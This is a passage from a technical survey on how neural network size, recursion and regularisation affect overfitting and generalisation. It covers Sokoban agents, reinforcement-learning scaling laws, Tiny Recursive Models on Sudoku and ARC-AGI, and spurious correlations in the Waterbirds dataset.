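
### Parameters, computation and architecture

The names "large" and "small" are a little misleading, because the large network had only 17% more parameters than the small one (2.04 million against 1.75 million) but needed about three times as much computation. Other tests in the study help to separate the effects of parameter count and computation.

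On a harder set of levels, Guez and colleagues compared their large network, which runs three modules three times each, with one that runs nine different modules once each. Both make nine module passes per move, but the nine-module network had about 2.9 million parameters, judging by the sizes of the other networks. It learned more slowly at first but ended slightly ahead, solving 94% of test levels against 91.5%. On the easier levels they finished about equal. Running a single module nine times, which takes no more parameters than the small network has, worked less well than running three modules three times. Extra computation also helped after training, when making the agents wait for up to ten steps before their first move let them solve about 5% more of the harder levels. More parameters and more computation both seem to help, so the difference between the two gaps is not due to parameter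 count alone.

Architecture mattered more than either. The table shows how many of the easier Sokoban test levels different networks solved after a billion training steps.

| Network | Parameters | Test levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional LSTM modules, run three times | 2.04 million | 99% |
| Residual network | 52.6 million | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 2.09 million | 92% |
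| LSTM with three modules run three times, without a grid-shaped memory | 2.15 million | 74% |
| Value iteration network | 62,506 | 56% |

The residual network had 26 times as many parameters as the best network and failed on four times as many levels. Three networks with almost the same number of parameters solved between 74% and 99% of levels.

The value iteration network at the bottom of the table has a built-in structure for finding routes on a map. This structure was well suited to a simpler task, in which the agent only had to walk around obstacles to a goal. A version with 19,978 parameters solved 97% of these mazes after ten million steps, while a plain convolutional network with 5.2 million parameters solved 90% and learned much more slowly early on. In Sokoban, where the boxes move and mistakes can be permanent, the value iteration network did worst. Its success on the mazes resembles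 that of the regression model with ten well-chosen features.

### Results that favour smaller networks

Berg's master's dissertation at Purdue University, *Increasing Policy Network Size Does not Guarantee Better Performance*, looks for exceptions to the trend that the Procgen and Sokoban results suggest. Berg varied the width of policy networks and measured their return in test environments without further training. Performance mostly rose with width or stayed near its best level, but within one range of widths the test return varied widely and the average return fell in both training and testing. In a separate scenario, performance rose with width up to a point and then declined.

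Berg suggests that the pattern is related to double descent, with some differences. In the classifiers that Belkin and colleagues and Nakkiran and colleagues studied, training error does not rise where test error peaks. Berg's policies, however, got worse in training as well as in testing, so they had not simply overfitted their training environments.

A peak of this kind might still lower training scores in reinforcement learning. In *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features*, Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues (2023) analyse a simple method for estimating how much reward will follow from each state. They found that performance drops suddenly where the number of parameters is about equal to the number of states visited. A policy that learns from poor estimates may play badly even in familiar environments. It is unknown whether this happened to Berg's policies.

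A smaller network had a clearer advantage in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023). The agent had to reach a goal in a small grid of four rooms. It learned from a replay buffer, a store of past steps reused during training, and trained on only 40 starting situations. One test kept the same rooms and goals but started the agent in a new place. The other also moved the doorways.

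The original network had three convolutional layers followed by four fully connected ones. Weltevrede and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller network, in which a single layer replaced the last three. Across 100 runs, the smaller network found the best route from more of the positions the agent could have reached in training, and it did better in both tests. They suggest that it may have overfitted less, but they do not test this.

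The large number of runs makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the smaller network has only about 5% fewer parameters than the original, about 1.35 million compared with 1.42 million, based on the layer sizes that Weltevrede and colleagues list. Most of the parameters are in the first fully connected layer, which both networks have. The experiment therefore shows that using two fewer layers helped on this task, but provides little evidence about what a much smaller network would do. Fewer layers may also have made training easier.

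The study's main finding is that the agent generalised better to new situations when it spent longer trying random actions, which gave its replay buffer more varied experience. Its training score hardly changed. The smaller network benefited slightly less from the extra variety, as one would expect if it had less overfitting to correct. Rajeswaran and colleagues' robots similarly coped better with disturbances after training from more varied starting states.

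### Why larger networks often fail to learn

Large networks have often performed poorly in reinforcement learning, for reasons that have little to do with memorising levels. *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that enlarging a network was not enough to improve performance, and noted that earlier work mostly attributed the problem to unstable training. However, *In Support of Over-Parametrization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports evidence in favour of wider networks on four OpenAI Gym tasks. Its experiments did not tune the training settings separately for each width.

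Part of the instability comes from the way agents learn values. Many methods train two networks together. One, the actor, is the policy. The other, the critic, estimates the total future reward from each situation. Nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so the critic trains towards a target that it partly calculates itself:

$$y = r + \gamma\,V(s')$$

Here r is the reward received, V(s′) is the critic's estimate for the next state, and γ discounts later rewards as before. If r is 1, γ is 0.9 and the correct value of the next state is 10, the target should be 10. If the critic overestimates the next state at 12, the target becomes 11.8, and training carries the error into the critic's estimate for the earlier state. The targets also move whenever the critic or the policy changes. An image classifier doesn't have these problems, because the labels on its training images stay the same throughout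 training.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how these moving targets can cause plasticity loss, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn from new experience. Its parameters can grow without limit, its features can collapse until they vary in only a few directions, and some units become dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, so if that happens for every observation, the unit contributes nothing and training no longer changes its incoming weights. According to Ma and colleagues, such problems get worse as networks grow.

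A large network with these problems can score badly on new levels, but it also scores badly on its training levels. A researcher who looks only at test scores could mistake these problems for overfitting. Shrinking the network might help in both cases, but a network that has stopped learning needs a different remedy from one that has memorised its training data.

Changes to the architecture remove much of the difficulty. Ma and colleagues tested three of them on simulated running tasks for a dog and a humanoid:

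- Layer normalisation rescales the values inside each layer to a common range, which helps stop them from growing or collapsing.
- Residual connections, the shortcuts in residual networks, make deep networks easier to train.
- A smoother response curve lets a unit keep learning when its input is negative.

They applied these changes separately to the actor, the critic and an encoder, which turns observations into features. They also enlarged the networks by up to five times in both width and depth, so parameter counts spanned three orders of magnitude. Encoders without layer normalisation did not train effectively even at the ordinary size. With all three changes and standard training, the encoder's performance did not drop as it grew to the largest size.

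The critic was harder to enlarge than the encoder. Large critics without residual connections collapsed, and even those with all three changes got worse unless the researchers also removed some of their connections. This difference supports the explanation based on value learning, because the encoder learns by predicting what will happen next and does not depend on the critic's moving targets. Using methods suited to each part, Ma and colleagues trained stable models with up to 362 million parameters. They measured return on the tasks the agents trained on, so their results show that large networks can learn those tasks, but not how well they would handle a new level or a different robot.

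### Size under a fixed computing budget

Recent work has also looked for scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from model size, data and computation. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that included Procgen and found that the least computation needed to reach a given return was related by simple power laws to model size and the amount of experience. That study measured the computation needed to reach a return, not the difference in return between training levels and new ones. The survey also warns that such laws come from a few chosen games and models.

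In the Google DeepMind study *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested their agents on game instances reserved for evaluation. The games were StarPilot and Craftax, a generated survival game in which players fight enemies and descend through dungeons. For each computing budget, the researchers trained networks of several widths, ten times each. A wider network uses more computation per screen, so it processes fewer screens before the budget runs out.

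They compared agents by letting every pair play the same 1,024 reserved instances and counting which agent scored higher on each. From these results they calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. For each budget C, they then estimated the best model size M, measured as computation per screen:

$$M^*(C)=a\,C^{\,d}$$

The exponent d was 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax. If the budget grows tenfold, the best StarPilot network becomes about 2.8 times larger (10^0.44) and trains on about 3.6 times as many screens. The researchers fitted the formula on smaller budgets and checked it on one ten times larger. It overestimated the best size by 31% in StarPilot and 3% in Craftax, with little loss in performance in either game.

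This qualifies the Procgen result, in which larger networks did better when all networks had the same amount of experience. When they have the same amount of computation instead, a network can be so large that it gets too little training, and a smaller one can play new levels better even if it overfits just as much. Zheng and colleagues do not report the gap between training and test scores or vary the number of training levels, so their study cannot show how overfitting changes with size.

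A Craftax agent trained according to the formula reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result. The new agent trained on 135 billion screens and the earlier one on 4 billion, so network size alone does not account for the improvement.

The best network size did not always increase with the amount of computation. In Craftax, the larger of two networks did better with 10^14 arithmetic operations, the smaller did better with 3 × 10^14, and the larger was ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues noticed that agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting and started entering the dungeon in the middle of this range. They suggest that the agents did not need extra capacity because they were replacing one skill with another, so the smaller network gained more from seeing additional screens. The agents' success rates at the two activities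 fit this explanation, but the researchers call it a conjecture, and a different training algorithm might not produce the same reversal.

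## Puzzle solvers with a few million parameters

Guez and colleagues' best Sokoban network ran the same modules several times before each move, which gave it more computation without adding parameters. Some recent puzzle solvers rely almost entirely on this kind of reuse. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 to 7 million parameters on most of its tasks. She reports that it beat much larger networks on hard puzzles and that adding layers made it worse.

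### One network applied many times

TRM is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues published earlier in 2025. HRM has two four-layer networks with 27 million parameters in total. One updates its state often and the other rarely, a design that Wang and colleagues justified by comparison with the brain. TRM replaces both with a single two-layer network.

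TRM works with the puzzle x, a draft answer y and a working state z, which holds intermediate results. Training on one puzzle follows this loop:

```
y, z = starting draft, starting working state
repeat up to 16 times:               # one round
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x + y + z)       # revise the working state
        y = net(y + z)               # revise the draft answer
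    loss = error of the answer in y
    adjust the weights of net
```

The same network revises both the working state and the draft, and it distinguishes the two tasks by whether the input includes x. Computing a loss after every round, a technique called deep supervision, trains the network to improve the previous round's draft. To save memory, the training algorithm traces errors back through only the last of the three repetitions in each round. A second output estimates whether the draft is correct, so that training can move on to another puzzle early. In tests, TRM always runs all 16 rounds.

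One round applies the two-layer network 3 × (6 + 1) = 21 times, so the data pass through 42 layers. A conventional network with 42 separate layers of the same kind would need roughly 100 million weights instead of 5 million, but would do about the same amount of arithmetic. Reusing weights therefore saves memory but not computation. Over 16 rounds, TRM does about as much computation as a 672-layer network.

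### Two layers against four

Jolicoeur-Martineau's main test of model size used Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very difficult Sudoku puzzles with 1,000 for training and about 423,000 for testing. Training also used 1,000 copies of each training puzzle, shuffled in ways that kept to the rules of Sudoku. The table compares TRM with HRM and several altered versions of TRM.

| Version | Parameters | Layers applied per round | Test puzzles solved |
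|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, two layers | 5 million | 42 | 87.4% |
| Four layers, fewer repetitions | 10 million | 48 | 79.5% |
| Separate networks for draft and working state | 10 million | 42 | 82.4% |
| Two layers, fewer repetitions | 5 million | 12 | 73.7% |
| Errors traced through the last two network calls only | 5 million | 42 | 56.5% |
| HRM | 27 million | 24 | 55.0% |

She doubled the number of parameters in two ways, and both lowered the score. She attributes the four-layer result to overfitting on too little data, and suggests that a tiny network with many repetitions avoids much of it. She also suspects that overfitting explains why repetition works so much better than a larger, deeper network, but says she has "no theory" to support this.

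The two- and four-layer networks have similar total depth, but the cause of their difference in accuracy remains in some doubt. The comparison includes only test accuracy, and training accuracy would help show whether the four-layer network had memorised its puzzles or was harder to train. The four-layer network also ran only 12 times per round instead of 21, so it had fewer chances to revise its working state.

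Chance may have contributed too, since Jolicoeur-Martineau lists a single score for each version. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained TRM twice with the same settings but different random starts. The two runs solved 88.4% and 88.1% of test puzzles at their best, but only 70.0% and 84.6% by the end of training. If the published scores come from the end of training, a difference of eight points between two runs could be due to chance.

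TRM's much larger lead over HRM is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because HRM also traces errors back through only its last two network calls. When TRM did the same, its score fell to 56.5%, almost the same as HRM's, so most of the lead depends on how TRM is trained. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also reports that a combination of changes raised HRM's score from 54.5% to 96.9%, well above TRM's.

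Extra layers were less harmful in another Sudoku experiment. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) tested networks that complete a grid over several steps. With ten steps, the share of valid grids rose from 85.0% for a 6-layer network with 10.6 million parameters to 95.2% for an 18-layer network with 31.9 million, then fell to 91.4% at 30 layers. With 40 steps, the 30-layer network scored 97.2% and the 18-layer one 96.6%. Running the 6-layer network's weights five times instead of once raised its score from 95.8% to 98.0%. Reusing weights therefore worked better than adding new layers, although larger networks usually did better than the smallest one.

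### Overfitting with five million parameters

TRM is tiny compared with a language model but large for its training data. It has about 5,000 parameters for each of the 1,000 distinct Sudoku puzzles it trains on. Glass and colleagues show that a network of this size can overfit badly.

They redesigned TRM to use a single state s instead of a separate draft and working state. Jolicoeur-Martineau had tried this and found that accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass and colleagues suspected that the separate draft acts as regularisation because it changes slowly and the final answer has to pass through it. They reproduced this effect by averaging new results into the state:

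$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\odot s + a\odot f\big(N(s)+x\big)$$

Here f is the network, N rescales the state, and a sets how quickly each entry changes. The fastest entries have a = 1, so each new output replaces the old value completely. The slowest have a = 1/49, so an entry at 10 moves only to 11 when the network's new output is 59. The network reads every entry, but the answer comes only from the slower half. During training, the researchers also varied the rates at random.

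All the networks in the next table have 5.03 million parameters and did the same amount of computation per round. The test scores are averages over two runs, measured at the end of training.

| Single-state network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging (a = 1 throughout) | 99.3% | 55.0% |
| The same rate for every entry (a = 1/7) | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| Full design | 95.6% | 91.2% |

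Without averaging, the network solved nearly all its training puzzles but only 52.5% and 57.4% of the test puzzles in the two runs. The full design scored 36 points higher on average with the same number of parameters. The small network had clearly overfitted, and regularisation fixed most of the problem without making the network smaller. Running the full design for 64 rounds instead of 16 in testing raised its accuracy to 96.7%, which added computation but no parameters.

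Glass and colleagues' own runs of TRM also overfitted. Average test accuracy peaked at 88.3% and fell to 77.3% by the end, while training accuracy kept rising. More varied data may help as well. SFPRM, a related recursive network, ended at 14.7% in Glass and colleagues' test with 1,000 training puzzles, but its developers report 96.6% after training on 5,000 distinct puzzles.

A designer can use far fewer parameters by building the structure of the puzzle into the network. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) connected the cells of each Sudoku by row, column and block and let them exchange messages. Their 16,000-parameter network solved about 99% of Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. The comparison with TRM is loose, because the best versions of their network also kept a record of which digits were still possible in each cell.

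Their other results show that building in the connections can greatly improve accuracy. A transformer with 32,000 parameters that had to learn the connections solved 96.9% of the Sudokus but only 18.6% of a set of mazes. A version with the connections built in solved 98.1% of the Sudokus and 99.4% of the mazes. Like the value iteration network that found routes efficiently in Guez and colleagues' study, networks with built-in connections can be small because their designers have supplied part of the solution.

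### Votes and puzzle identifiers on ARC-AGI

Sudoku has one set of rules, which a network can learn from many examples. ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published in 2019, has a different rule for every task, to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and asks the system to apply the same transformation to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%.

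A seven-million-parameter TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. A person solving a task looks at its example pairs and then at the new grid, but HRM and TRM receive only the new grid and an identifier for the task. During training, they learn a vector of numbers for each identifier, which must specify the transformation to apply.

The networks can learn these vectors because their training data include the example pairs from the test tasks. The training data leave out the answers to the test grids, so this is not cheating, but the networks do train on each task before solving it. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis by ARC Prize, which runs the test, found that HRM still scored 31% without the 560 other tasks it normally also trains on, compared with 41% in the original paper. Most of its score therefore came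 from training on examples of the evaluation tasks.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, studied one publicly released set of TRM weights on 400 tasks. In the standard procedure, TRM attempts 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, for example with rotated grids or exchanged colours. A program then reverses the changes and chooses the most common answer. The researchers tested TRM without the voting and with the wrong puzzle identifiers.

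| Procedure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 votes, correct identifier | 40.00% |
| One attempt on the original puzzle | 29.25% |
| 1,000 votes, same blank identifier for every task | 0% |
| 1,000 votes, random identifiers | 0% |

Voting therefore added almost 11 percentage points. The zeros are less surprising, because without the right identifier the network has no information about which rule to apply. The zeros do not show that TRM memorised the answers, because the answers were not in its training data. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier works like a key that retrieves a stored procedure for its task, though they call this a hypothesis and did not examine the network's internals.

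These findings weaken the claim that TRM is a small general reasoner. TRM finds the rule during training, by adjusting its weights and the task's vector until they reproduce the examples. The trained network has no vector for a new task, so it cannot use that task's examples without further training. The scores do show that a small recursive network can learn a rule from only a few examples and altered copies of them, then apply it correctly to a new grid. This ability is useful but narrower than working out an unfamiliar rule without training on it.

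HRM also solved some tasks that its developers had never seen. ARC Prize ran it on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and it solved 32%. The run, which included training, took more than nine hours. ARC Prize considers the drop from 41% to be on the high side of normal variation, but says that a system overfitted to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less. On the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

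The identifiers also make TRM much larger than the 7 million parameters usually given as its size. Jolicoeur-Martineau gave every altered copy of every task its own vector of 512 learned numbers. With 960 tasks and about 1,000 copies of each, that adds as many as 490 million parameters. Each prediction uses only one of these vectors, so they add almost no computation, but they add capacity to store information about particular tasks. Roye-Azar and colleagues likewise conclude that a substantial part of the system's effective capacity lies in these vectors.

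Extra recursion at test time added little to TRM's score. With voting, the released model scored 38.25% after one recursion step and 40.50% after four. ARC Prize similarly found that training HRM with repeated refinement raised its score by more than 15 percentage points, even when the model made only one round of predictions at test time. An ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, trained the same way, came within about five points of HRM. On ARC-AGI-1, the repeated losses during training seem to matter more than repeated reasoning at test time.

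### Comparison with language models

TRM became widely known partly because Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that it beat most of the language models in her comparison. Language models are networks that learn to predict text, and the largest have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The table shows some of the scores she listed in October 2025.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
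| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Network of HRM's size, direct prediction | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not listed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4, with extended reasoning | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Purpose-built system using Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

Two of the systems in her table already scored well above TRM. Language models then improved quickly. Chollet and colleagues report that by the end of 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and 54% with a program that made it check and refine its answers. By 2026 the best language models exceeded 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

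TRM's early lead over some language models and its later disadvantage don't isolate the effect of size, because the models were also trained differently. TRM trained specifically on ARC tasks, including the examples from the test tasks, whereas a general language model is usually given those examples in its prompt. Task-specific training also helps larger models. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, which scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, trained a network further on each new task. CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters, solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks after training from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes.

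TRM is clearly faster than language models. Roye-Azar and colleagues measured about 32 milliseconds per puzzle on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 4.2 seconds for Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. At those rates, 1,000 attempts in sequence would take about half a minute with TRM and 70 minutes with Llama. Size explains only part of this gap, because TRM also writes out the whole grid at once, while Llama produces its answer piece by piece.

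### Equal parameters and equal depth

A recursive network can have the same number of parameters as a shallow network or the same depth as a much larger one. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (Sirivella, Newaz and Melo, 2026) compares a version of TRM with both kinds of network. The researchers trained each network three times to write short Python programs from descriptions, for 40 passes over about 38,000 examples. They used a language model to rate the programs from 0 to 10.

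| Network | Total parameters | Outside vocabulary tables | Lowest validation loss | Rating | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, two layers run ten times | 27.8 million | 2.1 million | 1.28 | 2.85 | 3.0 seconds |
| Ordinary, two layers | 27.8 million | 2.1 million | 1.38 | 2.49 | 0.017 seconds |
| Ordinary, twenty layers | 46.7 million | 21.0 million | 1.15 | 3.12 | 1.25 seconds |

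Most of the parameters in the two smaller networks are in tables that convert words and symbols into numbers and back. The twenty-layer network has 1.7 times as many parameters in total, but ten times as many in the layers that process the text.

The recursive network predicted new code better than the ordinary two-layer network with the same number of parameters, and it received higher ratings. When Sirivella and colleagues compared the networks at their best points in training, the larger network did best on both measures. All three received low ratings, and the researchers had no tests to check whether the programs worked, so the ratings are useful mainly for ranking the networks.

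The recursive network did overfit less. At the end of training, its training and validation losses differed by 0.13, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary two-layer network and 1.04 for the twenty-layer one. The twenty-layer network's validation loss was lowest after 20 passes and then rose to 1.45. A comparison after 40 passes would therefore favour the recursive network, but stopping the twenty-layer network earlier gave a better model than either of the smaller ones.

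The recursive network resisted overfitting, but each of its training steps took about 175 times as long as a step of the ordinary two-layer network and 2.4 times as long as a step of the twenty-layer one. Part of the extra time came from deep supervision, which made the recursive network go through its whole loop three times in each step. The network also repeated its calculations for every new word or symbol it generated.

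Deep supervision also makes it harder to explain the recursive network's advantage. The two ordinary networks trained with a single loss per step, so the recursive network may have benefited more from its repeated losses than from its repeated layers, as ARC Prize's results for HRM suggest. Sirivella and colleagues propose that future work test a two-layer network with deep supervision but no recursion, which would help separate these effects.

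### Recursive language models and scarce text

Recursion gave similar but smaller benefits in a study of general language modelling. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) first trained ordinary transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words, which is very little text for a language model. Larger networks always fitted the training text better, but beyond a certain size their scores on new tasks levelled off or fell, especially with the least text.

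The best size depended on both the task and the amount of text. Scores for recognising grammatical sentences stopped improving at fairly small sizes. Scores on a test of facts about everyday concepts kept rising with size over much of the range, particularly with 50 or 100 million words of text. Gülbahar and colleagues suggest that the concept test depends more on remembered facts, which larger networks have more room to store.

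They then trained recursive networks that applied one shared block of layers 16 or 24 times. The scores below are averages over three runs. The overall score averages the tests of grammar and concepts with a third test, in which the network predicts the last word of a passage.

| Training text | Network | Parameters | Grammar | Concepts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | Ordinary | 28.7 million | 70.1 | 52.6 | 45.1 |
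| 10 million words | Recursive | 27.6 million | 71.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 |
| 100 million words | Ordinary | 1.22 billion | 79.7 | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| 100 million words | Recursive | 124 million | 80.1 | 58.7 | 61.9 |
| 100 million words | Recursive | 404 million | 80.7 | 60.3 | 63.9 |

With 10 million words, the recursive network was slightly better than an ordinary network of almost the same size. With 100 million words, the smaller recursive network matched an ordinary network ten times its size on grammar but did worse on concepts and overall. The 404-million-parameter version was slightly ahead overall. It used much more computation than the smaller recursive network, though Gülbahar and colleagues were not trying to save computation.

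An ordinary network can also use more computation by training on the same text more times. When the researchers gave ordinary networks enough extra passes to match the recursive networks' computation, the ordinary networks' scores fell. Recursion was therefore a better use of the extra computation when text was scarce. With 10 million words, however, the recursive networks' average score rose only up to 16 repetitions, then declined slightly. The researchers suggest that further recursion makes training harder.

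## Image classifiers that rely on misleading cues

Most of the studies discussed so far scored models by their average performance, which can hide a small group of examples that a model nearly always gets wrong. Such failures often occur when the training data contain a spurious correlation, meaning that a feature of the input, such as the blue water in the earlier example of boats, usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it.

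### The Waterbirds data and worst-group error

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes or the sea. A classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds in the training data have a water background and most landbirds have a land background, but in the test data each kind of bird appears equally often on both. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the size of each group:

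| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A rule that looks only at the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures right, or 95%. However, it gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. Worst-group error captures this failure:

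$$\text{Err}_{\text{wg}}(w)=\max_{g}\ \text{Err}_g(w)$$

Err_g(w) is the share of pictures in group g that model w mislabels. The background rule has a worst-group error of 100%, but its average error is only 5% because the average weights each group by its share of the training data.

A network can fit its training pictures from a rare group and still misclassify many new pictures from that group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues took a 50-layer residual network pretrained on another collection of photographs and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Waterbirds. It fitted every training picture in all four groups. On the test data, its average error was 2.7% but its error on the worst group was 40%, so it had overfitted on a rare group while generalising well overall.

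The researchers then tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. Group DRO and ordinary training both gave a worst-group error of 58.9%, since the network could fit every group in training either way. When the researchers made the penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger, the network could no longer fit all the training data. The stronger penalty helped only when combined with group DRO, which reduced the worst-group error to 13.3%, while ordinary training with the same penalty gave 62.2%.

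### Larger models when rare groups count for more

A small network can't fit everything either, so it might have a similar advantage. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by varying model size. On CelebA, they trained a ten-layer residual network at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed each picture through a fixed, pretrained 18-layer network and calculated between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output. They trained only a linear classifier on those features, much as Belkin and colleagues had done with handwritten digits.

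Their main experiments used reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each picture by a number that depends on its group:

$$\hat R_{\text{reweight}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w;x_i,y_i)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on picture x_i with label y_i, and p̂ is the share of training pictures in that picture's group. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land, and each of the four groups has the same total weight. The researchers also repeated the experiments with ordinary training, in which every picture counts equally. The table shows worst-group test errors.

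| Training and model size | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Reweighted, large models that fit all training pictures | over 60% | 42.4% or more |
| Ordinary training, all sizes | over 50% | about 44% |

With reweighting, larger models had a lower average error but a higher worst-group error. The best small models were a network of width 1 on CelebA and a classifier with 90 random features on Waterbirds. Neither fully fitted its training data; their worst-group training errors were 12.4% and 17.7%.

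Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so choosing a smaller network alone gives little protection from a misleading cue. Smaller networks helped only when training gave the rare groups more weight, which requires someone to identify the group of each training picture. This benefit also came with higher average error, at 11.3% for the small CelebA network compared with 4.6% for the largest network under ordinary training.

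### Why a large model memorises the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by the number of pictures that a model has to memorise. A large model can fit a picture that its main cue gets wrong by using accidental details of that picture, and this hardly affects its predictions for other pictures. Many different models can therefore fit the whole training set. Training a linear classifier for long enough leads towards the one with the smallest weights for a given margin of safety, much like the minimum-norm solution in regression:

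$$\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

The label y_i is 1 if picture i shows a waterbird and −1 if it shows a landbird. In the researchers' simplified model, the input x_i contains a cue from the bird, a cue from the background and many noise features that stand for accidental details. Memorising a picture requires extra weight on its noise features, so training favours the cue that leaves fewer pictures to memorise.

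The Waterbirds counts can illustrate the calculation. Suppose each cue is either 1 or −1. The background cue is always clear, but the bird cue is wrong for 10% of the pictures in every group, perhaps because those birds are hard to recognise. Each picture also has its own noise vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others.

1. A weight of 1 on the background fits all 4,555 pictures in which the bird and background match. This adds 1 to the squared norm ‖w‖².
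2. In the other 240 pictures, the background contributes −1 when the total has to be at least 1. The noise must make up the difference of 2, which takes a weight of 2 along that picture's noise vector and adds 4 to the squared norm.
3. Relying on the background therefore gives a squared norm of 1 + 240 × 4 = 961.
4. Relying on the bird leaves about 480 pictures to memorise and gives 1 + 480 × 4 = 1,921.

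The solution with the smallest norm uses both cues, with a weight of about 0.67 on the background and 0.32 on the bird. When the cues disagree on a new picture, the background determines the prediction. The model fits all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, but only through details that new pictures of waterbirds on land do not share.

A small model without noise features can't memorise its training pictures, so it inevitably makes some errors. With reweighting, the background rule is wrong on two groups that carry half the total weight, while the bird rule is wrong on only 10%, so training favours the bird rule. Without reweighting, the background rule is wrong on 5% of pictures and the bird rule on 10%, so even the small model learns the background rule. These calculations match the pattern in the experiments.

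They also show why reweighting does little for a large model. Reweighting changes how much each error counts, but a model that fits every training picture makes no errors in training. For linear models, reweighted and ordinary training eventually lead to the same classifier.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the explanation on 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of which had a misleading cue that matched the label. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and very large models had about 55%. The researchers then changed one property of the data at a time. Larger models no longer did worse when noise replaced the misleading cue, when all groups were the same size, or when the misleading cue was less informative than the true one. These results are stronger evidence than Hasani's saliency maps because the researchers changed the supposed causes.

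They also proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently large linear model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small reweighted one gets less than a quarter wrong. The proof assumes at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception, compared with about 19 in Waterbirds. It also assumes that the misleading cue is less noisy than the true one. They note that a network might prefer a misleading cue for other reasons, such as the true rule being more complicated.

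The type of cue matters in neural networks too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that classifiers relied almost exclusively on cues as simple as background brightness or watermark strength, and that their accuracy fell steeply on groups where the cue was misleading.

### Discarding most of the training data

Subsampling balances the groups by randomly discarding pictures until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 pictures per group, or 224 in total. Unlike reweighting, subsampling changes the number of pictures that a large model would have to memorise. The table uses the same invented 10% error rate for the bird cue in both sets.

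| Training set | Main cue | Pictures to memorise | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,795 pictures | Background | 240 | 961 |
| All 4,795 pictures | Bird | 480 | 1,921 |
| Balanced set of 224 | Background | 112 | 449 |
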